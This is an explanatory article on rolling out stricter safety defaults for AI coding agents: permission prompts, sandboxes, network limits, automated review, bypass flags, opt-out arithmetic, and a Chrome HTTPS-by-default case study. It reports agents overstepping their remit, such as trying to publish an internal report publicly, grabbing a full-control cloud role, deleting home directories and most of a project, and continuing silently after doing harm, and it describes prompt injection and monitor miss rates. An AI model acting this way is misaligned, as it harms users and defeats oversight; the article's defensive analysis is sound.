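# How to roll out stricter safety defaults for AI agents without users switching them off

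## What agent safety defaults do and how users get round them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call online services, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. The most common kind so far writes and maintains software. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Copilot CLI (GitHub) can all work on a developer's own machine, with that developer's privileges. Vendors ship these agents with safety defaults, which are protective settings that apply unless the user or an administrator changes them. A default may make the agent ask before it runs a command, keep it away from files outside the project, or cut off its network access.

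Vendors sometimes tighten these settings, which breaks some existing set-ups. Owners can then adapt their set-ups or turn the protection off, often with a single flag. Whether a vendor can tighten a default without leading more people to disable it depends on what the defaults do and why so many people disable them already.

### What the defaults guard against

A company might have an agent update its project's dependencies (the outside packages of code that the project relies on) every night at 2 a.m. The agent reads the manifest, which lists the packages and their versions, then downloads newer versions from a public registry and runs the tests. It fixes whatever the new versions broke and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer looks at in the morning. The run is headless, meaning that nobody is present to answer the agent's questions.

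The most obvious danger is a destructive mistake. For example, an agent might run into a version conflict, decide to delete old files and delete the wrong ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~", failed to escape the character, and deleted the user's home directory. Another agent removed the entire toolchain while trying to fix a missing header file.

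An agent can also go well beyond what the user asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from within the company. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked both attempts.

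Attackers can also plant instructions in the web pages, issue trackers and project files that agents read, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. The nightly updater is exposed to it because it reads release notes written by strangers. It also runs the strangers' code, which can do harm without fooling the model. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary build command sets off a malicious package's build script, which reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

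### The main kinds of default

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The command shown to the user may not show what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In a headless run, no one is there to answer the prompt, so Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the owner has provided for it in advance. The simplest way to do that is with an allow-rule, a stored instruction that permits a class of actions without asking. If the nightly job runs with no further settings, the agent can read the manifest and do little else.

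A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's commands. It doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, so it works equally well at any hour. But the boundary can be a poor fit for the work. Package managers keep files outside the project, so the updater's install may fail although nothing is wrong, while everything inside the project stays exposed. Zhong and colleagues found this poor fit in 41 of the 290 reports of file damage they studied. Sandboxes also vary in what they cover. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists the file-editing tools and the connectors to outside services among the things that run outside it.

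Network limits set which hosts the agent's commands can reach. Codex starts with the network off, so the nightly updater cannot download anything until its owner allows access. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase with network access installs the dependencies. The system then removes the stored secrets, and the agent works offline by default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the managed policy used inside the company, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The nightly updater might need only one permitted registry, and a script that stole a key would then have few places to send it.

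In automated review, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised. In Claude Code, where the feature is called auto mode, reads and most edits inside the project pass without review, and nearly everything else that no rule settles goes to the reviewing model. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but usually not the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot reach it directly. By default it lets the agent install packages declared in the manifest and push a branch of the project's own repository, but it blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved. It would therefore allow the nightly updater's work, as long as the updater leaves the merge to a person. It might also allow a declared package that an attacker has secretly compromised,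 so it is worth keeping the sandbox and the network limits even where review is on.

Codex applies review more narrowly. Its reviewer sees only the actions that already need approval, mostly those that cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI says this changes who reviews those actions but doesn't give the agent new permissions.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users set the scope of an agent's access, 15 ask for approval at runtime and 14 accept policies written by users. The survey found none that relied on a model to check an action against the user's intent, but that finding soon became outdated. Anthropic had released auto mode as a preview in March, OpenAI followed with its own reviewer in April, and by late November automated review was the default for interactive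 Claude Code sessions on every plan.

The two vendors now have rather different defaults. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) listed the same sandbox and network defaults at the end of August.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves risky actions | A second model | The user, unless they choose automated review |
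| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On, with writes limited to the workspace |
| Network for shell commands | No fixed limit outside the sandbox | Off |
| Name of the bypass mode | `bypassPermissions`, or the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short |

Gemini CLI is closer to the older pattern. Zhong and colleagues found that its built-in tools need the user's approval to write inside the project and block access to files outside it, and that its sandbox is optional. They found the same arrangement in Copilot for the VS Code editor. Salerno, Gao and colleagues note in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that Copilot CLI distinguishes a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer.

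### Ways round a default

Bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts or automated checks, is the bluntest way round the defaults. Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, and doesn't show it again once they accept. A few guards stay on in this mode. The agent still stops before a command that it recognises as deleting the home directory or the root of the file system, and refuses the command if nobody at the terminal answers within two minutes. Anthropic has since added a switch that turns off this guard too, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. In Codex, the `--yolo` flag removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. A user who only wants to stop the prompts could set the approval policy to `never` and keep the sandbox, but `--yolo` is easier to remember.

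Users can weaken a default one approval at a time by choosing "Don't ask again". In Anthropic's example of the prompt Claude Code shows before running a test suite, the option below the plain "Yes" is to stop asking about `npm test *`. Anthropic notes that this choice is permanent within the project directory for shell commands but ends with the session for file edits. The choice can also cover more than people expect. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt in which the user wants one word replaced in one file, but the remembered approval would cover `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. Wang and colleagues add that these grants only widen, because no system they examined has a principled way to narrow them.

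Some users write their own broad allow-rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. Python will run any program it is given, so the rule covers almost anything. The paper also describes a configuration file that gave the agent standing permission to launch a second copy of Codex in bypass mode.

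Users can avoid stricter defaults without changing any settings by pinning an old version. Codex used to accept a `--full-auto` flag for unattended work, first as a normal option and then with a deprecation warning. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reported the flag's removal in August. Anyone whose nightly script still uses the flag has to edit the script or stay on the previous release. Version 0.150.0 gives users another reason to pin. According to Vaughan, its sandbox now blocks file accesses that it cannot match to a rule, and Linux users who relied on the old leniency may see new "permission denied" errors after upgrading. Users who pin also miss every later protection. For example, Claude Code versions older than 2.1.257 lack the default block on asking a cloud machine for its own credentials.

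Finally, a user can move to another tool. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Cursor's built-in tools could read and write both inside and outside the project without asking, and OpenCode had no sandbox at all, so a developer who finds one agent too strict can easily find a less strict one. None of the studies discussed here counts the people who pin an older version or leave, and a vendor's usage data will show only that a departing user stopped using the tool.

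### How common it is

Anthropic published the most direct figures in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 62% figure is hard to interpret because it combines two very different behaviours. It counts a developer who once told Claude Code to stop asking about the test suite the same as one who works with no checks at all, and Anthropic does not give the split. The 25% figure is a better guide to how often protection is off, but it counts sessions rather than people and leaves out headless runs such as the nightly updater. It also does not separate sessions in a disposable container, where Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode for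 unattended work, from sessions on a laptop with production passwords.

Careful users would also approve 97% of requests if nearly all of them were harmless, and most probably are. Anthropic interprets the figure as a sign of reflexive clicking and points out that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But users often reject a plan just to get a better one, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The company's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because they let most of the dangerous commands through.

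When Anthropic published these numbers, it was also launching a replacement for prompts, which gave it a reason to show prompts in a poor light. OpenAI was in the same position in April. Still, the two competitors describe the same habits. Trębacz and colleagues list users who switch to full access, write over-broad rules or approve commands they do not understand, and attribute all three habits to the friction of constant approval. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), a smaller piece of evidence from outside the vendors, cites a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some kind of agent action without a close look.

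The consequences of switching protection off are harder to establish. Zhong and colleagues' 290 public reports of agents misusing files date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and a national vulnerability database. Eighty involved auto-approval, where the user had let the agent act without prompts, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that the user could not recover. Vendors should worry most about the pattern in one report, in which a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

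These reports are good evidence of how things go wrong but poor evidence of how often, because they are complaints and leave out sessions without problems. If about a quarter of all sessions run without checks, as in Anthropic's data, auto-approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference to the risk. It appears in 80 of the 290, or 28%. The two figures cover different tools and dates, so the near match doesn't show whether auto-approval adds risk. Without knowing how many sessions ran with and without checks, nobody can use the 80 reports to work out how much more dangerous bypass mode is. Another 83 of the 290 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. An agent did the first round of labelling for most of the set, and the researchers then checked it by hand.

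### Why people stop reading

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default, though these answers overlap somewhat. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate.

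Familiarity was the main reason interviewees paid less attention to permission requests. One had worried about permissions at first, saw the same kind of request again and again, and "stopped caring". The number of requests also wore people down, and one participant complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Deadlines had a similar effect. A participant with three hours to deliver just generated the code, tested it and shipped it. Several interviewees, quite sensibly, paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, which limited the damage a bad approval could do. A vendor that adds frequent prompts to a working sandbox may gain little protection from them while teaching its users to approve requests without reading them.

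Users still pay closer attention to some requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. More than half would never give an agent administrator rights. But they seem to have stopped reading repeated requests that look alike. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn vendors against treating repeated approval as a preference, because the user may only have been tired.

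All of this is self-reported, and the researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and referrals, so people with strong views about agents are probably overrepresented. They also did not record which tool each survey respondent used, so we cannot tell from the answers whether one vendor's prompts tire people faster than another's.

### What this means for a stricter setting

Suppose the vendor of the nightly updater turns network access off by default. The next download fails, and in the morning the owner finds a message about a blocked connection instead of a pull request. The owner could look up how to allow access to a single registry, or could add the bypass flag to the script, see the job succeed the next night, and leave the flag in place indefinitely.

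The flag turns off the new network limit for the job, along with the sandbox and the automated review, which had never blocked it. The job now runs with less protection than it had before the vendor introduced the limit. Other users never noticed the change and are safer because of it. A stricter setting protects only the sessions in which it stays on, so a vendor can't tell whether users as a whole are safer just from how many dangerous actions the new rule stops in testing.

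## Calculating how much protection survives the change

A vendor can combine how well a control works and how often people leave it on in one number. Let b be the share of sessions in which the control is off, and let c be its catch rate, the share of dangerous actions it stops when it is on. Effective protection, the share of dangerous actions that the control stops across all sessions, is then

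(1 − b) × c

A control that catches 80% of dangerous actions when it is on, but is off in a quarter of sessions, stops 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, of them overall.

The formula assumes that safety checks catch nothing in a bypassed session. This is nearly right for Claude Code's bypass mode, where few checks remain besides the guard on deleting a home directory. The main exception in Anthropic's documentation is the deny rule, which a user or administrator writes to block a class of actions, even in bypass mode. The formula also assumes that the average session is equally dangerous whether the control is on or off. This assumption is much less certain, and if it is false, the formula needs another term.

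### The break-even point

Suppose a change moves the share of sessions with the control off from b₀ to b₁, and the catch rate from c₀ to c₁. Users as a whole are safer only if

(1 − b₁)c₁ > (1 − b₀)c₀

or, solving for b₁,

b₁ < 1 − (1 − b₀)c₀ / c₁

Suppose a vendor replaces permission prompts with automated review. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and automated review caught 89%. Let b₀ be 25%, the share of interactive Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. Effective protection before the change is 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%. If nobody else turns the control off, it rises to 0.75 × 89%, or about 67%. The gain would disappear only if b₁, the share of sessions in bypass mode after the change, reached about 88.5%.

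Suppose the vendor tightens automated review so that it catches 95% instead of 89%, again starting from b₀ = 25%. If no one else opts out, effective protection rises from about 67% to 71%. But if b₁ passes about 29.7%, which takes fewer than five extra opt-outs per hundred sessions, users are less protected than before.

The starting share b₀ drops out of the calculation if the vendor looks only at sessions that had the control on before. If a fraction d of those turn it off, the change helps only when d is less than 1 − c₀/c₁. That limit is about 85% in the first example and 6.3% in the second. If c₀ were 95% and c₁ were 98%, it would be only 3.1%. Replacing a weak default can therefore improve protection even if many people opt out, but tightening a good one helps only if almost nobody does.

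b can also fall. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted automated review because its engineers, tired of permission prompts, were moving towards bypassing checks entirely. If a vendor with an 89% catch rate reduced b from 25% to 15%, effective protection would rise to about 76%. That is a bigger gain than raising the catch rate from 89% to 95% would bring, even if no one opted out.

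The catch rate, c, is hard to measure to within six points. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. So c is about 83% on the real actions and 94% on the synthetic ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30% from sampling error alone. A vendor has to test the old rule and the new one on the same set of dangerous actions, because otherwise an apparent improvement may come from the choice of set.

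The set should also include dangerous actions that never reach the control. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode does not review file edits inside the project.

### When bypassed sessions are more dangerous than others

Suppose a bypassed session contains h times as many dangerous actions as a session with the control on. For every dangerous action in a protected session there are h in a bypassed one, so the total is proportional to (1 − b) + bh. The control still stops only (1 − b)c of them. Effective protection becomes

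(1 − b)c / ((1 − b) + bh)

When h = 1, this is the original formula. With b = 25% and c = 89%, raising h from 1 to 2 lowers effective protection from about 67% to 53%.

The break-even opt-out rate also falls. If h stays at 2, tightening from 89% to 95% stops helping once b₁ passes 28.0%, instead of 29.7%. For replacing prompts with automated review, the break-even point falls from 88.5% to about 83%, which is still so high that the drop barely matters.

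h could be above one, because people may turn checks off for long, ambitious tasks in which the agent has more chances to do harm. It could also be below one, because some bypassed sessions run in disposable containers, where deleting the home directory does no lasting harm. If h were 0.5, effective protection in the example would be 76%. A vendor could estimate h by running its reviewing model in log-only mode on a sample of bypassed sessions and a sample with the control on, then comparing how much it would have blocked in each.

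The people who leave because of a new rule may also differ from those who were already in bypass mode. A new network limit drives out jobs that use the network, like the nightly updater, but gives the owners of other jobs no reason to leave. So the vendor should measure d as a fraction of dangerous actions, not of sessions. If the sessions that leave contain, on average, three times as many dangerous actions as those that stay, the tightening to 95% is a net gain only if no more than about 2% of protected sessions leave.

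### What the vendor has to record

It helps to log the mode at the start of each session and where that mode came from. Claude Code uses a launch flag if there is one, then a settings file, then the built-in default, so changing the built-in default affects only sessions where neither a flag nor a settings file sets the mode. Headless runs need a separate count because, in version 2.1.302 and later, they start in Manual mode when no mode is set, while interactive sessions start with automated review.

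A session's starting mode can be misleading because the user can change modes later. One Claude Code launch flag starts a session in an ordinary mode but adds bypass mode to the list that the user can cycle through with Shift+Tab. A user could switch to bypass mode after two minutes and work without checks all afternoon, and a vendor that logged only starting modes would count the session as protected. Claude Code can export usage data to a customer's own monitoring system, and Anthropic's documentation describes an event for each mode change that records the old mode, the new mode and usually what triggered the switch. With events like these, a vendor can calculate b as a share of actions instead of sessions.

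Broad allow-rules weaken protection without changing the mode. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand. The company counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. Under manual approval, the catch rate for these users is therefore lower than for testers who see every prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules and restores them when the user leaves the mode. A vendor therefore needs to log how broad each user's rules are along with the mode.

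Existing logs do not always separate these cases. In the data that customers can export from Claude Code, the label "config" covers approvals by a stored rule, company policy, an earlier grant in the same session or the permission mode. An administrator cannot tell from this label whether a narrow rule for the test suite or bypass mode approved an action. Newer versions of Anthropic's desktop app do record the permission mode and the reviewing model's verdict for Cowork tasks.

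Version numbers show which installations are pinned to an old release, but only over time. An installation that is one release behind may update tomorrow, while one that skips every release after the stricter one is probably being held back on purpose.

Losses from users leaving are the easiest to miss because those users' sessions also drop out of the denominator. For example, a vendor has 1,000 sessions, 250 of them in bypass mode. It tightens its rule to stop 95% of dangerous actions instead of 89%, and the users behind 75 of the 750 protected sessions move to a competitor. The vendor's dashboard now covers 925 sessions, 27% of them bypassed, and shows effective protection rising from 67% to 69%. If the 75 sessions now run with no protection, effective protection across the original 1,000 has fallen to 64%. If the competitor's tool stops more than 35% of dangerous actions, the original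 users are still better protected overall than before the change.

### Why some users should stay on the old default

If a vendor only compares b before and after the change, the difference will include the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. The share of Claude Code users with hand-written allow-rules was already growing by roughly five points every five weeks, so the vendor could easily have blamed a new default released in June for that growth. An influx of new users could also lower b even if nobody changed their habits. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study in which new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

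To measure the effect of the change, the vendor can keep a randomly chosen group on the old default and compare it with users on the new one over the same weeks. Because the choice is random, the groups should differ only in their default. The vendor can also estimate how many people left because of the change, even without seeing where they went. If 4% of the old-default group stop using the product and 6% of the new-default group do, the change probably drove away the extra 2%. For the comparison to be valid, the vendor must count everyone in the group they started in, including those who leave.

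Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for an experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, which let researchers check observational methods against the true effect. Those methods were often biased, and some got the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests has the same problem, because those customers chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway.

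How long to keep the group is less clear. The workshop participants thought effects rarely change direction over time, and Sigerson and colleagues cite a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. *SQR* (2018), a guide to ramping up online experiments, warns that many long-term comparison groups run for months without teaching anyone anything. It recommends them only where there is strong reason to expect users' responses to change over time.

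Safety defaults seem to meet that condition, since the early response could be too high or too low. Some of the reaction to any visible change wears off. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test of a page announcing changes after an app update, with about 300,000 users in each group. The effect on page views shrank rapidly and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the third week. But opt-outs can accumulate, because someone who adds a bypass flag to a script has no particular reason to remove it. Short tests also over-sample the most active users, as Sigerson and colleagues note, and a job that runs at the end of each month may not break until the test is over.

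With a comparison group, the vendor knowingly leaves some people on what it believes is the less safe setting. Those people miss the most protection when the improvement is large, as in the move from 13.6% to 89%. But a change that large would still help at almost any plausible number of opt-outs, so the group can be small and short-lived. In a move from 89% to 95%, users who are held back miss little protection, and the vendor does not know whether the change will help. About 1,400 users in each group, with one session counted per user, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in b from 25% to 29.7%. Counting many sessions from the same person as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. For companies, it makes sense to assign whole organisations, since one developer's bypass flag in a shared script affects colleagues too.

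### What the vendor cannot see

Some users send no data. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that anyone can turn off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to the company, with one environment variable. As of May 2026, telemetry was off by default for most customers who reached Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. The missing sessions are unlikely to resemble the rest. Before version 2.1.302, for instance, headless runs with telemetry off could start in a different mode from other headless runs. A vendor that assigns comparison groups through settings fetched from its servers also can't assign sessions that never fetch them.

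The vendor can still put bounds on b, the share of sessions in bypass mode, when some sessions are invisible. If 10% of sessions are invisible and 25% of the visible ones are in bypass mode, the true b is between 22.5% (if all the invisible sessions have the control on) and 32.5% (if none do). That 10-point range is wider than the whole margin for tightening from 89% to 95%.

Customers also wrap agents in their own software. A wrapper may approve every permission request while the agent's settings still show Manual mode. Another customer may run the agent in bypass mode inside a locked-down virtual machine with no network. The vendor would count the first session as protected and the second as unprotected, when the opposite is closer to the truth.

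### Measuring harm directly

Given these gaps, a vendor will also want to check whether harm has gone down. Incident reports are the most concrete evidence, but people report only what they notice. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In cases where the researchers could tell whether the victim knew, 10% of victims found out late and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases that victims never discovered, which typically involved silent theft of credentials. A network limit mainly prevents such thefts, so it could work very well and hardly change the number of complaints. An internal log like the one Anthropic keeps of its own agents' misbehaviour can capture more, though a company's own engineers are not typical users.

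Grading sessions can detect harm that nobody reports. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

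These percentages describe flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rate for each mode. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm overall. Users also chose their own modes, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual group may have had more opportunities for serious damage. Grading a random sample of sessions from each arm of an experiment would avoid both problems, but the sample would have to be large because serious harm is rare.

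In a planted test, the vendor inserts a dangerous action and sees whether the control stops it. This is the cleanest way to measure c, because the vendor knows exactly how many dangers it planted. But it cannot measure b, because everyone in the test has the control on. The conditions are also artificial. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own data to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. A vendor could get closer to normal work by planting harmless imitations in the ordinary sessions of customers who had agreed to it, if enough of them agreed and the volunteers weren't just the most careful users.

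## How Chrome made HTTPS the default

Google's Chrome browser made the same kind of change on a much larger scale. In 2015 Chrome loaded most pages over unencrypted connections. Since autumn 2026 it has asked users before opening any public site that doesn't support encryption. The new default interrupts visits to websites that Google doesn't own and can't fix, and users can turn it off. This is probably the longest well-documented case of a vendor breaking other people's systems by tightening a default.

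### What the new default protects against

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. It sends everything as plain text, so a network attacker (anyone who controls part of the network in between, such as a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi) may be able to read or change the traffic. HTTPS is the encrypted version. It also makes the site prove its identity with a certificate, which a certification authority issues after checking who controls the site's name.

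HTTPS protects only the connection. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), Felt, Barnes and colleagues point out that a network attacker can still see the server's name, and that HTTPS does not prevent attacks that exploit flaws in the website itself.

In *HTTPS by default* (2025), Thompson, Acer and colleagues from Chrome's security team explain that an attacker who can tamper with traffic needs to hijack only one unencrypted page load to deliver malware or a fake site. The user may never notice the unencrypted request, because when someone types an address and the browser contacts the site over HTTP, the site immediately redirects to its HTTPS version. An attacker can answer that first request in the site's place.

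Even when nearly all pages use HTTPS, people can still be exposed often. Suppose someone opens 50 pages a day, with the HTTP pages scattered among them at random. If 95% of pages use HTTPS, the chance of loading at least one unencrypted page that day is 92%. At 99%, it is still 39%. Real HTTP pages cluster on particular sites, so many people would have a lower chance than this.

### Making HTTPS cheap before penalising HTTP

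In 2015, only about 30–45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, according to Thompson and colleagues. If Chrome had warned about every HTTP page then, someone who opened 1,000 pages a week would have seen 550 to 700 warnings.

Google and others first made it easier for website owners to adopt HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority that Google helps to fund, automatically issued free certificates and had more than 20 million active by January 2017. Publishing platforms such as Squarespace added HTTPS for the sites they hosted. Felt and colleagues credit these two developments for the growth of HTTPS among less popular sites. In a list of about a million websites, the share that offered HTTPS at all rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017. Google also built managed HTTPS into one of its hosting services.

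Website owners had reasons besides security to switch to HTTPS. Google's search engine gave HTTPS sites a slight boost in its rankings, and browsers began to reserve some new features for them. The White House budget office required HTTPS on federal websites.

Chrome then began to label the sites that had not moved to HTTPS. *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (Schechter, 2016) announced the plan four months before the first label appeared. Studies had shown that users don't read a missing padlock as a warning, but also that they stop noticing warnings that appear too often. In January 2017, Chrome 56 therefore marked as "Not secure" only the HTTP pages that collected passwords or credit card numbers, where an eavesdropper could do the most damage. Later versions extended the label to HTTP pages where the user typed anything, and to every HTTP page in Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode.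 In July 2018, Chrome 68 put it on all HTTP pages.

By then far fewer pages needed the label. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* reported that between Schechter's announcement and July 2018, the protected share of Chrome traffic on Android rose from 42% to 76%, and the number of the top 100 sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83.

HTTPS was already growing quickly before Chrome introduced the labels. Felt and colleagues found that the share of 100 top non-Google sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% between February 2016 and February 2017, and Chrome showed its first labels only in the last few weeks of that period. Some site owners may have switched early because they had read the announcement of the labels. Google published no comparison with users who didn't see the labels, so nobody can separate the labels' effect from that of free certificates, search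 rankings and other changes at the time.

Most of the gain in HTTPS page visits came from a small number of sites. In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Savage and Voelker (2018) observed that most visits used HTTPS only because the minority of sites that were popular supported it. Felt and colleagues had predicted that less popular sites would take another five years to adopt HTTPS unless there was a breakthrough from a tool or hosting service. They recommended working through hosting companies and makers of server software, which could upgrade many sites at once.

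### Why the labels stopped being enough

Around 2020 the share of visits on HTTPS reached about 95–99%, depending on the platform, and then largely stopped rising. Google's 2023 announcement, *Google Chrome moving towards HTTPS by default*, gave a slightly lower estimate, with a "stubborn 5-10%" of traffic still on HTTP.

*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a label could not deal with the remaining insecure connections. Many users don't notice it. Chrome can't display it on a page that redirects immediately. And it appears only after the browser has made the connection, when an attacker may already have read or changed the data.

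The redirects also help explain why some owners had done nothing. A company might serve its whole site over HTTPS at `www.example.com` but leave `example.com`, which only redirects visitors there, on HTTP. Neither the company nor its visitors would see a "Not secure" label. Thompson and colleagues say that moving to HTTPS was not especially hard for many of the organisations behind the most HTTP traffic, but had simply not received attention.

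Next, in 2023, Chrome began to try HTTPS first for every link, even one that specified HTTP, and to fall back to HTTP if that failed. This fixed out-of-date links without asking users anything, and most would not notice the change. It doesn't stop an active attacker, though, who can trigger the fallback by making the HTTPS attempt fail.

To close that gap, Chrome had to ask the user before falling back. Its "Always Use Secure Connections" setting already did this, and Google extended it in stages.

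| When | Who got the warning |
|---|---|
| 2022 | People who turned on the setting themselves |
| By August 2023 | Signed-in members of Google's Advanced Protection Program |
| 2025, Chrome 141 | A small percentage of users, as an experiment |
| April 2026, Chrome 147 | More than a billion users who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing |
| Autumn 2026, Chrome 154 | Everyone who had not already chosen a different setting |

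The second and fourth groups had asked Google for stronger protection, so they were probably more willing than most to put up with a warning. A smooth launch among them would be weak evidence of how other users would react. The Chrome 141 experiment was a better test because Google tried the setting as a default on people who had not asked for it.

Google announced the final step on 28 October 2025 and promised it for Chrome 154 in October 2026. Its engineers had already contacted some of the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic, and expected them to move to HTTPS before the change. Google also advised site owners and IT departments to turn the setting on early to see what it flagged. Chrome then switched to a two-week release cycle, and *The Chrome HTTP Warning Is Now On for Everyone* (Digital Matters, 2026) dates the stable release of version 154 to 22 September. Owners who had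 planned for October may have had just under eleven months to prepare instead of twelve. Google has since set a deadline of 15 March 2027 for a full-page warning about sites with a certain kind of certificate (Simons, 2026, *Chrome will start showing a full-page warning for some websites in March*).

### The exemption for private addresses

The largest source of remaining HTTP traffic was private sites, which exist only on a home or office network, such as a router's settings page at `192.168.0.1` or a company's internal home page at `intranet/`. Their owners can't easily switch to HTTPS. For example, millions of routers use the address `192.168.0.1`, so it has no single owner who could get a certificate for it.

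Google exempted internal addresses from the warning. Excluding them from the count raises the HTTPS share of visits from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. On Android and Mac, the share exceeds 99%. Linux probably changes most because developers and office workers use so many internal pages, and they would also have seen the most warnings they could do nothing about.

The exemption leaves private sites open to an attacker on the local network. For example, someone on the same Wi-Fi might be able to read the password a user types into the router's settings page. Thompson and colleagues describe the loss of protection as small for people who rarely visit private sites. By the same reasoning, the loss is larger for people who visit them all day, although the exemption also spares them the most warnings. Chrome keeps a stricter version of the setting that covers private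 sites, and a company can enforce it on its employees' browsers.

Google also removed one good reason for public sites to stay on HTTP. Some manufacturers host a public web page that configures a device in the user's home. Browsers normally block an HTTPS page from contacting a device over HTTP, so these pages had to stay on HTTP. According to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), Chrome 142 introduced a permission that lets an HTTPS page reach local devices once the user agrees. Manufacturers could then move their pages to HTTPS without breaking the product.

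### How Chrome avoids repeating itself

When a user chooses to continue to an HTTP site, Chrome remembers the decision for 15 days, and each new visit restarts the 15 days, according to Chromium's guide for site owners, *Adapting your website for Chrome's “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*. Someone who checks an old HTTP weather page every morning may therefore see only one warning, but someone who opens it once a month sees a warning every time.

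If Chrome warned on every HTTP page, a Windows user who opens 1,000 pages a week and has the average share of HTTP would see about 50 warnings a week. Exempting private sites cuts that to about 20. In the Chrome 141 experiment, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. The rest of the drop must come from Chrome remembering users' decisions and from the uneven spread of HTTP, since a few heavy users raise the average above what the median user visits.

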